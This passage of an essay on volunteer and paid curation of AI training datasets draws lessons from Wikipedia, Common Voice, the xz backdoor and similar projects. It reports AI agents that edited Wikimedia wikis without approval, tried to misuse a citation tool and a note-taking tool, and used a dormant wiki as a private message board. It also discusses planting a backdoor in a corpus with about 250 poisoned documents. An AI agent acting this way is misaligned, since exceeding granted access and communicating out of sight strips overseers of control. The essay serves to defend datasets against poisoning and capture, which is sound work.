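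Filters such as TraceGuard remove some good examples along with the poisoned ones, and a volunteer who has one of their first ten examples rejected may stop contributing. A crawled corpus mostly avoids this problem because nobody tells the owner of a web page that a filter dropped it. A project that accepts contributions could hold suspicious examples for review, explain the delay, and reject them only after a person has checked them.

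### Cheap text and slow checking

AI-written text adds to the volunteers' work and makes honest newcomers harder to recognise. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on recently created pages, with thresholds set to give about 1% false positives. Both flagged a markedly higher share of these pages than of pages from before the release of GPT-3.5. Critical Playground's *Wikipedia vs the Machines* cites the 2024 result that more than 5% of new English pages contained significant AI-written text.

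In 2023, volunteers formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal with AI-generated text. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the founders used ChatGPT to imitate the suspicious writing and learned its stock phrases. Those phrases are no longer enough to identify AI text. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder who also wrote the March 2026 rule on AI text, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that volunteers now also examine editing histories and check whether each citation supports its claim.

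*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the interview and describes one of the project's examples. An article on a species of beetle cited real German and French sources that were off-topic, and the French one was about a different animal. Somebody had to find and read both sources to catch that, whereas a patroller who sees half an article disappear can put it back in a second.

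Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university teachers assign Wikipedia articles as coursework, found the same problem on a larger scale. In more than two-thirds of the student articles its detector flagged, information cited to a real source didn't appear in that source, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Its paid staff spent far longer cleaning up these articles than the students probably spent writing them.

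Volunteers do similar work unpaid. One reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts," and another complained about how much time experienced editors spent on fake references. Beginners can't easily take over the checking, so the extra work falls on the editors who are hardest for Wikipedia to replace.

AI also makes it harder for editors to judge newcomers. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, explained in its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that editors used to trust people whose writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Now AI can produce such writing for anyone. Patrollers already tended to suspect badly formatted articles by honest beginners, and they now have reason to suspect polished ones too.

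To protect newcomers, WikiProject AI Cleanup's guide advises volunteers to talk to a suspected AI user first, explain the rules and ask when they are unsure. A high detector score isn't enough to justify skipping the usual deletion discussion. These protections are sensible, but each one takes more of the volunteers' time.

AI could do some of the checking as well. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, said in June 2026 that the site doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He was worried about invented facts, which newer models produce less often. Invented facts are a smaller risk when a model only points to a citation and a person reads the source before changing anything. One volunteer has already built such a tool, and Lebleu says it still makes mistakes. Even so, it could save hours of reading if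 it misses few bad citations.

### Who would patrol a corpus nobody reads?

Administrators told the Foundation's researchers that they were motivated mainly by their effect on the site. They wanted to help others, fight misinformation and keep Wikipedia reliable, and 81% were proud of the work. One former administrator most enjoyed "seeing things that weren't getting done, done." Recognition and friendships mattered less. This is mildly encouraging for dataset projects that can offer little credit, though people who need recognition may already have quit as administrators.

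Reviewing a training corpus would frustrate volunteers who want to see the effect of their work. A patroller who removes a false sentence from Wikipedia knows the next reader won't see it, but removing one page from a corpus of trillions of tokens probably won't change how the resulting model behaves. A reviewer searching for planted documents would find nothing most weeks, and couldn't tell whether the corpus was clean or they had missed something.

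The project could mix known bad pages into the review queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they caught. That would give them some sense of progress and keep them alert. It would also measure how much they miss, which Wikipedia has trouble doing. The test pages would have to stay out of the corpus.

Even with better feedback, the project would struggle to find people. Wikipedia attracts volunteers by letting them write about things they like, and a few later take on the chores. Most eligible editors who didn't want to become administrators preferred to keep writing. Volunteers curating a crawled corpus would have only chores to do. Contributed fine-tuning datasets are more promising because people can write examples, see their names in the record, and come to care about what others add.

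Some people would have their own reasons to work on a crawled corpus. Speakers of a small language may want models to handle it properly, and a few of the editors interested in becoming Wikipedia administrators wanted to help "underrepresented communities find a voice." Researchers who use a corpus also benefit from cleaning it. These motives could bring 30 people together for a weekend to label pages in their own language, but they seem much less likely to keep the same people checking every monthly release for years. A project should therefore offer short jobs with a clear end.

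Reviewers of crawled pages would escape most of the harassment that administrators face, because the people who wrote the pages rarely know what happened to them. But reviewers would still have to agree on what counts as racist or obscene, and arguments within a team seem to be what drives volunteers out. Having three people label each page separately, as in the procedure for turning a rule into a filter, limits those arguments to the wording of the rule.

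Abusive text may also wear reviewers down over time. In an experiment listed in the US National Science Foundation's public archive, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts, and some of their breaks included pictures of baby animals or landscapes. The pictures did little to help, and people who had moderated longer reacted more negatively.

*All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) analysed private logs from 126 subreddits and over 900 moderators, and found that the public record greatly understated moderators' work. A dataset project that wanted to credit its reviewers would have to decide what to count. A public score for pages reviewed would reward speed and penalise careful reviewers who spend ten minutes on one doubtful page. Naming reviewers in the documentation for each release would be simpler and harder to game.

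### What money could pay for

Paying people is the obvious way to get work done that nobody enjoys. The table shows the estimated cost of some of the jobs a corpus would need, assuming $20 an hour and 30 seconds a page, and excluding training and management.

| Job | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1,000 pages that a filter removed | 8 | $170 |
| Have three people each label 3,000 pages under a new rule | 75 | $1,500 |
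| Produce 450,000 ratings to train a classifier | 3,750 | $75,000 |
| Review one month's reader comments that pass the filters | 23,000 | $460,000 |
| Read random pages from a billion-document corpus for a 95% chance of finding one of 250 planted ones | 100,000 | $2 million |

A university group could pay for the first two jobs, and a modest grant would cover the third. The comments would cost over $5 million a year. The random search would be a very poor use of money at any wage, because readers would find only about three of the 250 planted pages on average for $2 million, and only if they could recognise them.

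Payment works best for a fixed amount of work whose quality somebody can check. Reading a random sample is a good example because volunteers tend to choose the interesting pages, and the sample is only useful if people read the dull ones too. Software maintenance is another example, and a few paid days a year might have kept Portuguese Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot running.

Paying for output without checking it can create more work for volunteers. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays monthly stipends to translators who add articles to Wikipedia and use AI for most of the work. Editors began finding errors in the translations, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*. One draft about a French family cited a page of a book, and Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, had to look up the book to check the citation. Paid labellers would also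 be tempted to let a model do the reading, so a project would need to include pages with known answers in their work too.

It is harder to pay people to decide what counts as harmful. The most likely sponsors are companies that train models, and they have their own preferences about what stays in the data. Even if a sponsor never interfered, people who lost an argument would suspect that it had. It would be safer to pay an organiser who recruits volunteers, mediates quarrels and explains the rules to newcomers, but has no vote on the rules. The surveys on quitting suggest that volunteers need this help most.

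The project also needs successors for maintainers who leave. If nobody volunteers to moderate an online community, its quality may fall, and moderators sometimes close it rather than let others run it. Closing a dataset does little about the copies people already have, but leaving it online without a maintainer is worse. Images in the NudeNet dataset stayed available for about six years before anyone got the child sexual abuse material removed. Tired maintainers may also hand control to whoever offers to help, as the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression program, did to an attacker. A project could reduce both risks by paying at least one maintainer and choosing a successor before that person wants to leave.

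## What if the attacker becomes a moderator?

An attacker who can't get a bad page past a project's trusted reviewers may find it easier to become a reviewer and approve it. A hold period has the same weakness, because it depends on trusted editors. A dishonest reviewer could also do harm without adding anything. Dropping honest sites that contradict a false claim, or mislabelling the examples that train a classifier, would look like ordinary work.

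The best-documented cases come from Wikipedia and from open-source software.

### Croatian Wikipedia

The founding editors of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) use 15 interviews, mostly with Croatian and Serbian editors, to reconstruct what happened next. One of the new administrators was for a time practically the only active *bureaucrat*, the role that can appoint and remove administrators. Another brought in friends as administrators and installed two *checkusers*, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts and are supposed to catch people running several. One of the two checkusers later fabricated data.

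The group rigged administrator elections with fake accounts and agreed on its positions in private chats. When an editor pointed out the site's far-right bias, an administrator blocked the editor, citing a rule against hate speech. Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp."

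*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that editors had complained about the problem since about 2007 and newspapers had covered it since 2010. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students not to use the site. But the local administrators who should have dealt with the complaints were responsible for the problem.

In November 2020, after a public discussion, volunteers from the wider Wikimedia movement finally banned Kubura, the group's leader, from every Wikimedia site. One participant said Kubura had an "army of socks," meaning fake accounts. Many of the other administrators had also lost their positions by then.

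The Wikimedia Foundation later published a disinformation report by an outside expert, who began work in February 2021. The report came out that June without the expert's name. The expert concluded that ideologically driven users had dominated the site and that Wikimedia's shared process for handling complaints had failed, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new accounts. The Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation hadn't adequately understood some of the risks.

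### Chinese Wikipedia

From 2012, a Chinese Wikipedia user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russia, mixing real history with invented events. She posed as a scholar of Russian history and ran other accounts that supported her. Editors came to trust her, so the hoax stayed hidden for a decade without her needing an administrator's powers.

In June 2022 a Chinese novelist, Yifan, came across Zhemao's article on a silver mine at Kashin while looking for material for a book. Yifan had Russian speakers check the references, and they found that cited pages or editions didn't exist. After Yifan published the findings online, editors blocked Zhemao's accounts and deleted most of the articles. Zhemao apologised and admitted that she was a housewife with no advanced degree who wasn't fluent in Russian or English. She had put Russian sources through machine translation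 and made up whatever she couldn't follow.

Dumps made during those ten years would have included her articles. Google released multilingual BERT in 2018, so its training text probably contained both her invented history and the captured site's account of Jasenovac.

### The xz backdoor

Many Linux systems include the compression program xz. Lasse Collin had maintained it mostly alone for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting improvements in October 2021. In the spring of 2022, accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited the work, that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By March 2023, Tan was publishing releases.

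In February 2024 Tan published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the program. On 29 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, revealed it after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Linux distributions quickly went back to older versions, before the backdoor had reached most of their stable releases. Nobody has publicly identified Tan. The accounts that pressed Collin may well have belonged to the same operation, but nobody has proved it.

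Outsiders ended all three cases. Yifan and Freund also found the problem by chance, so there may be similar cases where nobody got lucky.

### Undeclared AI agents

Tan spent more than two years winning control of one project. AI agents could let an attacker sustain that kind of campaign with much less effort, and some agents have already been editing wikis without disclosure.

On 5 October 2026 Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published a statement about agents that the Foundation believes OpenAI operated. The agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without approval, though "almost all of them were testing edits in 'sandbox' areas," according to extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). General readers don't see those pages. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation thinks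 was an attempt to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.

The agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. They sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data, or used its sites to coordinate. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment.

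Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves them, but nobody sought approval for these agents. The rule doesn't stop operators who ignore it, because an undeclared agent looks like any other user. According to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), Deckelmann's team began to investigate only after reading reports of similar activity elsewhere, and she stressed how difficult it was to work out who was responsible. The Foundation has paid security staff, which most dataset projects lack.

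Misuse of a neglected site can go unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months, according to independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used wikis this way (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

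Volunteers do catch some AI agents. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes one that wrote articles on subjects such as scalable oversight, an area of AI safety research, before editors banned it.

We have no sign that any of these agents sought a trusted role. But projects grant permissions to accounts with a record of tidy, useful contributions, and agents can now produce such contributions in quantity. One operator could maintain dozens of these accounts across different datasets, so a good record will probably become weaker evidence of good intentions.

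### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each safeguard would have stopped each case. For the agents, it covers only the edits to the citation tool, since the sandbox tests did little harm.

| Safeguard | Croatian Wikipedia | Chinese Wikipedia | xz | Agents' citation tool edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned permissions | No | No | No | Probably |
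| Elections | Only with strict voting rules | No | No | No |
| Two-person approval | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably |
| Checks for Sybil accounts | Only if outsiders ran them | Partly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Public logs | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes, with power to act | Yes | Possibly | Only afterwards |

Earned permissions keep out attackers who are in a hurry. If only established editors could have changed the citation tool's settings, new agent accounts couldn't have touched them. But Tan and Zhemao both put in years of work, and on Croatian Wikipedia the group itself decided who deserved promotion. It helps to limit each permission to a single job. Tan's useful patches justified accepting more patches, but not letting Tan publish releases.

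Elections need good rules about who can vote. Serbian Wikipedia requires voters in administrator elections to have had an active account for at least three months and to have made a minimum number of recent edits. It also has a procedure for removing administrators, which the Croatian edition's page on administrators still lacked in June 2021. Kharazian and colleagues think these rules, along with the Serbian edition's early willingness to promote newcomers, help explain why it escaped capture.

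That explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two wikis using a few participants' memories. Serbian also has more native speakers, about 7.3 million against 4.9 million, so its Wikipedia has more potential editors. And the Serbian edition may not be a clear success. The Signpost (2026) reported that the Foundation had banned a group of editors, prompting public reactions on Serbian Wikipedia. Outside media mostly described them as ultra-nationalists, while The Signpost described a mix of government supporters, opponents and people with little interest in politics.

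Serbian Wikipedia's openness in appointing administrators would also be dangerous for a dataset. One of its founders gave administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, which made it hard for a single clique to dominate. The same policy would have given Tan those rights within weeks. This is less dangerous on a wiki because other administrators can undo almost anything a bad one does. A dataset project could be just as open about labelling and appeals, but should be much stricter about who can publish a release.

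Two-person approval might have stopped the xz backdoor. Part of the backdoor was in the archive that Tan published but not in the project's public code, so a second maintainer who rebuilt the archive from that code could have found a mismatch. A reviewer who only read the public changes might have missed it, because Tan had disguised the rest of the backdoor as test files. In the Croatian case, the second approver would have been another member of the group. Approvers therefore need to be independent, for example by working for different institutions. Zhemao's articles would have needed an approver who read Russian and was willing to look up the books.

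Checks for Sybil accounts failed on Croatian Wikipedia because the group controlled the checkers. Its fake accounts gave "the appearance of grassroots support," according to a University of Washington summary quoted in The Signpost (2024). Checkers from outside the project could have exposed those accounts and the ones that backed Zhemao, though not the falsehoods in her articles. Mailing lists like the one for xz have no such checkers, and a careful attacker can give every account its own internet connection to avoid detection. A maintainer under pressure could at least check whether the people complaining had ever contributed.

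Public logs did not prevent any of these cases, but they made the cleanup much easier. Editors could look up everything Zhemao had written, and the Foundation published a list of the agents' edits.

An outside audit would have helped most on Wikipedia. A Russian reader who checked a handful of Zhemao's citations should have found the fraud years earlier. The Croatian edition had many unofficial auditors, but no one with enough authority acted on what they found until 2020.

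A dataset project could have somebody who isn't a maintainer audit 100 random decisions by each moderator every year. If one in 20 of a moderator's decisions were dishonest, and the auditor could recognise them, the audit would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. It would be much less effective against a moderator whose only dishonest decisions were to approve hidden poison, because the auditor couldn't recognise it.

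### A dataset with three maintainers

Suppose, hypothetically, that anyone in a trusted role has a 1% chance of being dishonest. English Wikipedia, with 838 administrators, would then have about eight dishonest ones on average. It can survive them because hundreds of other administrators can see what they do and undo it. Captures like Croatian Wikipedia's happen only in communities small enough for one group to hold most of the powers.

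If a dataset had three maintainers, the chance that any of them was dishonest would be only about 3%. But a dishonest maintainer might be able to approve data, change the filters and publish a release without anyone else checking. In one routine update, they could add the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor, and nobody could then recall the downloaded copies.

Requiring two maintainers to approve each release would cut the risk from 3% to about 0.03%, because two of the three would have to be dishonest. This assumes their honesty is independent, which it wouldn't be if one had recruited the other.

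Small projects also lack the outside help that Croatian editors eventually got. There is no wider movement of dataset volunteers to appeal to, and no shared body that can remove a maintainer. The company that hosts the files can take them down, but only if it knows about the problem. Freund noticed the xz backdoor because it slowed logins, whereas poisoned data has no visible effect until somebody trains a model on it, and perhaps not even then.

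### Signed releases and change logs

A maintainer signs a release by using a secret digital key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. If the code is valid, someone with the secret key signed the release and nobody has altered it since. This protects users when an attacker breaks into a download site and swaps the files. It doesn't protect them from a dishonest maintainer, and Tan had signed the bad xz releases. Signatures would protect users better if their software rejected any release that hadn't been signed by two people.

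A public change log lists every addition, removal and filter change, with the reason and the accounts that proposed and approved it. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that rewriting an old entry breaks the chain. Anyone can apply the listed changes to the previous release and compare the result with the new one, and any unlogged change will show up as a difference. The xz project also had a public history, but its published archives normally contained some generated files that weren't in it, so a mismatch didn't look suspicious. A dataset project should therefore aim for no unexplained differences.

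Rebuilding a fine-tuning dataset this way would be quick. A corpus of trillions of tokens would take far more computing, but volunteers could divide it up, with 100 groups each rebuilding a different 1% of the files. Together they would check every file, whereas one group rebuilding a random 1% would have only a 1% chance of checking a file that an insider had tampered with.

The log would have to leave out removed CSAM links, and a dishonest maintainer could use that exception to hide other deletions. The project could limit this abuse by allowing private entries only for removals, publishing the number of private entries in each release, and letting a child protection hotline check them.

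Comparing a release with the log would not catch planted documents that someone had openly added and approved, because the two would match. Once the documents were discovered, though, users could see which releases contained anything the same account had added or approved, and return to the last release from before that person joined.

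## How well has volunteer curation of training data worked so far?

Volunteers have done well at short, simple checks, such as whether a recording matches a written sentence. Several projects have collected tens of thousands of judgements within weeks. Keeping volunteers for years has been harder, and in one of the longest-running projects, recordings arrive faster than volunteers can check them. None of these projects was designed to test whether volunteers would catch deliberately poisoned data.

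### Votes on recordings

Mozilla Common Voice collects speech that anyone can use to train speech-recognition programs. Volunteers read sentences aloud on its website, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether each clip is valid. Clips are marked valid after two votes in favour or invalid after two against. According to *Common Voice* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, clips with too few votes at release time go into a category called "other".

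The listener sees the sentence on the screen and can compare it with the recording in seconds, much as a patroller compares an edit with the text it replaced. But unlike most Wikipedia edits, recordings need approval before they can be used, so they sit unused if nobody checks them.

Many volunteer recordings sit unused. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025) put the December 2025 version at 38,932 hours in 289 languages, with 25,886 hours validated. Over the previous three months, the total had grown by about 3,000 hours and the validated part by about 1,300. In a later version, 26.0, about 25% of the scripted audio and about 40% of the spontaneous speech still needed checking, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* post. Spontaneous speech is probably harder to check because the speaker isn't reading from a script.

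*From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) compared five languages in the December version of Common Voice. The table adds the English and Spanish datasets from the next version, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

| Language | Hours recorded | Share validated |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | 429 | 87% |
| English | 3,766 | 73% |
| Arabic | 157 | 58% |
| Uzbek | 265 | 38% |
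| Pashto | 2,769 | 35% |
| Urdu | 302 | 27% |
| Spanish | 2,275 | 26% |

The differences seem to depend more on whether each community has people who like checking clips than on how many people record them, since nearly 27,000 people have recorded Spanish clips and only 4,639 have recorded Persian ones.

The Pashto dataset had less than two hours of audio in mid-2023. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes how the organisers expanded it, partly through tutorial videos on recording and validating clips. By December 2025 it had 2.4 million clips, but almost 1.6 million still lacked enough validation votes. The average clip lasts about four seconds, so just playing each of those clips twice would take roughly 3,600 hours.

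Listeners had approved 687,158 Pashto clips and rejected 41,244, or about 6% of those they had decided on. Most checks therefore confirm that a recording is good, which may be one reason people prefer recording to checking.

A few people also did most of the recording. Jahani and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for validated Pashto clips, on a scale where 0 means everyone contributes equally and a value close to 1 means one person contributes nearly everything. A program trained on these clips may work very well for a few voices and poorly for the rest, even though volunteers voted to approve every clip.

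### One bad contributor, thousands of votes

Common Voice volunteers review each clip separately, so the project deals poorly with a contributor who keeps submitting bad ones. In a 2022 thread on Mozilla's forum, *Certain English Female Contributor Submitting False Data*, a new volunteer complained that every four to six clips came from the same person, who read only part of the sentence or said something else. Another user replied that the only remedy was for two people to reject each recording.

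The site had a report button, but it saved only the sentence, not the recording, and the software that built the dataset did not use the reports. Özden (2022) added in *Limited validation rights for contributors in CV website needed?* that the database kept no statistics on users' behaviour and that people could contribute without registering.

Most bad contributors probably mean no harm. In *Follow up bad recordings-users @ common voice project*, a Dutch reviewer estimated spending about 10% of their reviewing time on two people's recordings. One seemed to have a broken microphone, and the other was mixing up two languages. A short message to each might have fixed the problem, but the reviewer didn't know their usernames.

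Mozilla's staff may see more than reviewers can. When users worried about a top contributor called "robovoice", a reply in *The top contibutor's name is robovoice, should we be worried?* said that nothing in the submission or validation patterns suggested abuse. These are only forum posts, and the site may have changed since, but they show how much Common Voice's reviewers would gain from something like Wikipedia's numbered warnings.

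### Volunteers who write the examples

Two projects asked volunteers to both write and check fine-tuning data. OpenAssistant recruited more than 13,500 people in 2023 to write chatbot conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and gave about 461,000 quality ratings, nearly three per message. Aya, organised by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, gathered about 204,000 examples in 65 languages from around 3,000 people. Its volunteers could write new examples, correct existing ones and rate one another's work.

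These projects resemble Wikipedia more than a crawled corpus does, because contributors had accounts, could see what others had written, and could choose between writing and reviewing. They also show that volunteers will produce a fine-tuning dataset of useful size if they can make something themselves. But quality ratings wouldn't reveal that a well-written answer was poisoned.

### Rating web pages, one language at a time

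Hugging Face, which hosts many open datasets, asked volunteers to rate pages from FineWeb2, its multilingual web corpus. It planned to use the ratings to train a classifier for each language to pick out educational pages, as it had done for English with ratings from a language model. Volunteers rated how educational each page was and flagged pages that were malformed or in the wrong language. Hugging Face called these flags "problematic", but they didn't cover illegal or abusive content.

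The start was impressive, with 321 people submitting 34,571 ratings in about two weeks (Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C* (2024)). By July 2025 the total was 58,185 ratings from 465 people, and the main effort was over (Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025)). The latest count is 58,188 ratings from 466 people (Hugging Face's *fineweb-c*).

About 59% of the work happened in the first two weeks. Volunteers also contributed unevenly, with 368 people giving fewer than 100 ratings each and the ten most active giving 30% of the total. One person rated nearly all the pages in Bavarian, Palatine German, Middle High German and Old High German.

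Of the 28 languages that reached the target of 1,000 rated pages, seven had a single rater. These raters did a great deal for their languages, but nobody checked their ratings. The whole dataset averages about 1.3 ratings per page, so most pages have only one. A careless or dishonest rater would be hard to detect, because there are few other ratings to compare theirs with.

Volunteers had less to do in an earlier audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2021). For that paper, 51 people from the language-technology research community checked samples from web-crawled datasets in about 70 languages. They usually read 100 sentences from each sample, recorded whether the text was in the labeled language, and flagged anything offensive or pornographic. A native English speaker could check 100 well-formed sentences in under two minutes, while someone using a dictionary to check an unfamiliar language could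 need two hours. For some languages, none of the sampled sentences were in the right language.

Automated filters had let those datasets through, and a volunteer could spot the problem almost immediately from a small sample.

### Keeping the disagreements

Most of these projects combine several opinions into one label, but the Polish community SpeakLeash kept the spread of opinion. It asked volunteers to sort short Polish texts into five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The texts came from anonymised chatbot prompts and social media, and the survey assigned them at random.

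Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, report that more than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts, including 25,000 ratings in the first week. Each text got seven or eight ratings on average. The researchers trained a classifier on the percentage of raters who chose each category, so a text that 66% of raters called hateful had a different label from one that all of them called hateful. Experts reviewed controversial cases.

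On real chatbot prompts, 78% of the smaller classifier's flags were correct, compared with 32% for an existing Polish classifier of the same size. The new classifier wrongly flagged 0.63% of harmless prompts, and the existing one 4.7%. The existing classifier was trained partly on translated data, so the result fits the idea that native speakers catch things translation misses. The test doesn't prove this, since the two classifiers differed in other ways and the researchers were testing their own classifier.

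The classifier did worst on hate and best on sexual content and self-harm. Wróbel and colleagues think this is because people disagree more about hate. They don't report how often raters agreed, arguing that such measures assume one correct answer. That is reasonable for insults, but without those figures there is no simple way to tell whether raters disagreed because a text was hard to judge or because they were careless. They also left out disinformation, partly because judging it takes factual knowledge that may change.

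In *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), twelve Wikipedia editors used a labelling tool for a week while patrolling. They chose edits, labelled each as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith, and recorded their confidence. They could then discuss an edit and agree on a *primary label*, while the tool kept everyone's individual labels.

The group labelled 757 edits. Of those added while all 12 participants were active, 79% got labels from at least two people. In one disputed case, an editor had split a link in two. Some participants called this damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the sentence easier to read and said the guideline wasn't strict. The record of that disagreement is more useful to a dataset builder than a four-to-three vote because it shows that the rule is unclear.

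Kuo and colleagues tested the group's Wikibench labels on 33 edits where they differed from those of an older system, which had one person label each edit. Five other editors judged these edits without seeing the earlier labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. The test was small and covered only edits where the two systems differed, but it suggests that discussion brought labels closer to what the community thinks.

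Wikibench's labels also reversed a comparison between two models. The Wikimedia Foundation had found that its newer revert-risk model beat an older one, ORES, when it judged both by which edits people had reverted. On Wikibench's labels, ORES did better, scoring 0.84 against 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Editors revert edits for many reasons besides damage, so a filter trained on past removals may copy habits that are hard to defend.

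Wikibench's participants had an unusually strong reason to take part, since the labels concerned software they used every day. The researchers also paid $150 to each participant who would accept it, and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days. All 12 labelled more than required. Nobody yet knows whether they would have kept labelling for a year.

### Who builds the datasets

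Volunteers mostly join open language-model projects after the big decisions have been made. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 such projects, ranging from grassroots groups to large companies. They found that a selected, centralised group usually did the early work and wider participation came after release.

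Builders filter pretraining data early, so outsiders usually first see a corpus after its main filters have been applied. Developers on Hugging Face also tend to gather around a new model and then move on to the next, according to earlier research that Linåker and colleagues cite. Maintaining a dataset takes more sustained attention.

More than 1,000 people from 66 countries took part in BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, although Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government supported its computing.

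The French company Pleias built Common Corpus, a large collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. Langlais (2025) reports in *Common Corpus* that two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of their size, so the data is good enough to use. Open Future's *Common Corpus* presents the project as an effort to support strong data commons. But a commons, as Tarkowski and Warso use the term, needs a community that governs the resource as well as files that anyone can download. So far Pleias's staff have built the corpus, and the project would still need to find volunteers willing to maintain it.

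Volunteers also face legal risks that employees don't. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that many open projects have no legal entity responsible for what they publish. A foundation or company that owns the dataset can limit the liability of individual contributors and hire a lawyer when someone threatens to sue.

### Reports and removals

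Each dataset on Hugging Face has a public discussion page where anyone can describe a problem or propose a change to the files. The dataset's owner decides whether to accept the change. Users can also report a dataset to Hugging Face's staff. Common Voice has a button for reporting faulty sentences, and its Pashto release lists 4,230 reported sentences. FineWeb2 has a removal form, which matters because the automatic cleaning can leave names and phone numbers in the text, as *EngGPT2* notes.

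There is very little evidence on how fast anyone acts on these reports, because private forms, unlike Wikipedia's page histories, leave no public record. The best-known case is discouraging, since about eight months passed between the first forum posts about illegal images in LAION-5B and the dataset's withdrawal. Hugging Face's discussions are dated, so a researcher could measure how long owners take to reply and how many never do.

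Baack and colleagues recommend that every dataset builder have a plan for removing content, but they note that removals conflict with reproducibility. If a dataset changes with every removal request, two researchers who download it a month apart have different data and can't check each other's results. Common Voice's quarterly versions are a sensible compromise. An item may still stay up for up to three months after someone asks for its removal, so serious cases would need an emergency release.

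### The arithmetic for a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning data suits human review much better than web text because a dataset can be small enough for people to read. Alpaca, a widely copied early fine-tuning set, has 52,000 examples. If three people each spent a minute on every example in a set that size, the review would take 2,600 hours. A hundred volunteers could do it in half a year at an hour a week each. Paying reviewers $20 an hour would cost $52,000.

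The same review of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents would take about 1.2 billion hours, or the full-time work of 600,000 people for a year.

Volunteers have already done work at the smaller scale. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave about three times as many ratings as this review would need. SpeakLeash's volunteers gave 40 ratings each on average, and at that rate a project would need 3,900 people to complete the review.

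Common Voice's voting rule would reduce the reviewing time. If the first two reviewers agree, a third can't change the majority, so a project needs a third reviewer only when they disagree. If they disagreed on one example in ten, the review would take 1,820 hours instead of 2,600.

The project would also have to decide how many objections are enough. Suppose each reviewer independently spots 80% of bad examples and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. Requiring objections from two of three reviewers would catch about 90% of the bad examples and wrongly reject under 1% of the good ones, or fewer than 400. Acting on any single objection would catch 99% of the bad examples but would also flag about 7,400 good ones. Acting on one objection makes sense if it only starts a discussion, as in Wikibench, but it needs all three reviews every time.

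A person can read about 250 words in a minute. Many newer examples are far longer, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems or records of a model using software. One person would need more than two million hours to read the 45 billion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 models after pretraining. Full human review is therefore realistic for a small set that people have carefully written or chosen, but not for everything developers now use after pretraining.

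### Which institutions are missing

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares projects like these with the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that lasting systems tend to share eight features, including monitoring, penalties that grow with the offence, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.

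Garrido-Merchán rates Common Voice as strong on three of Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources. It has clear boundaries, its rules fit what people contribute and take, and it organises work at several levels. Graduated penalties are among the least developed features across shared AI resources, and LAION-5B originally lacked both these and monitoring. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, which Garrido-Merchán calls "a map, not a measurement", but the projects' own documents and users largely support the finding that penalties are underdeveloped.

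| Project | Monitoring | Graduated penalties | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
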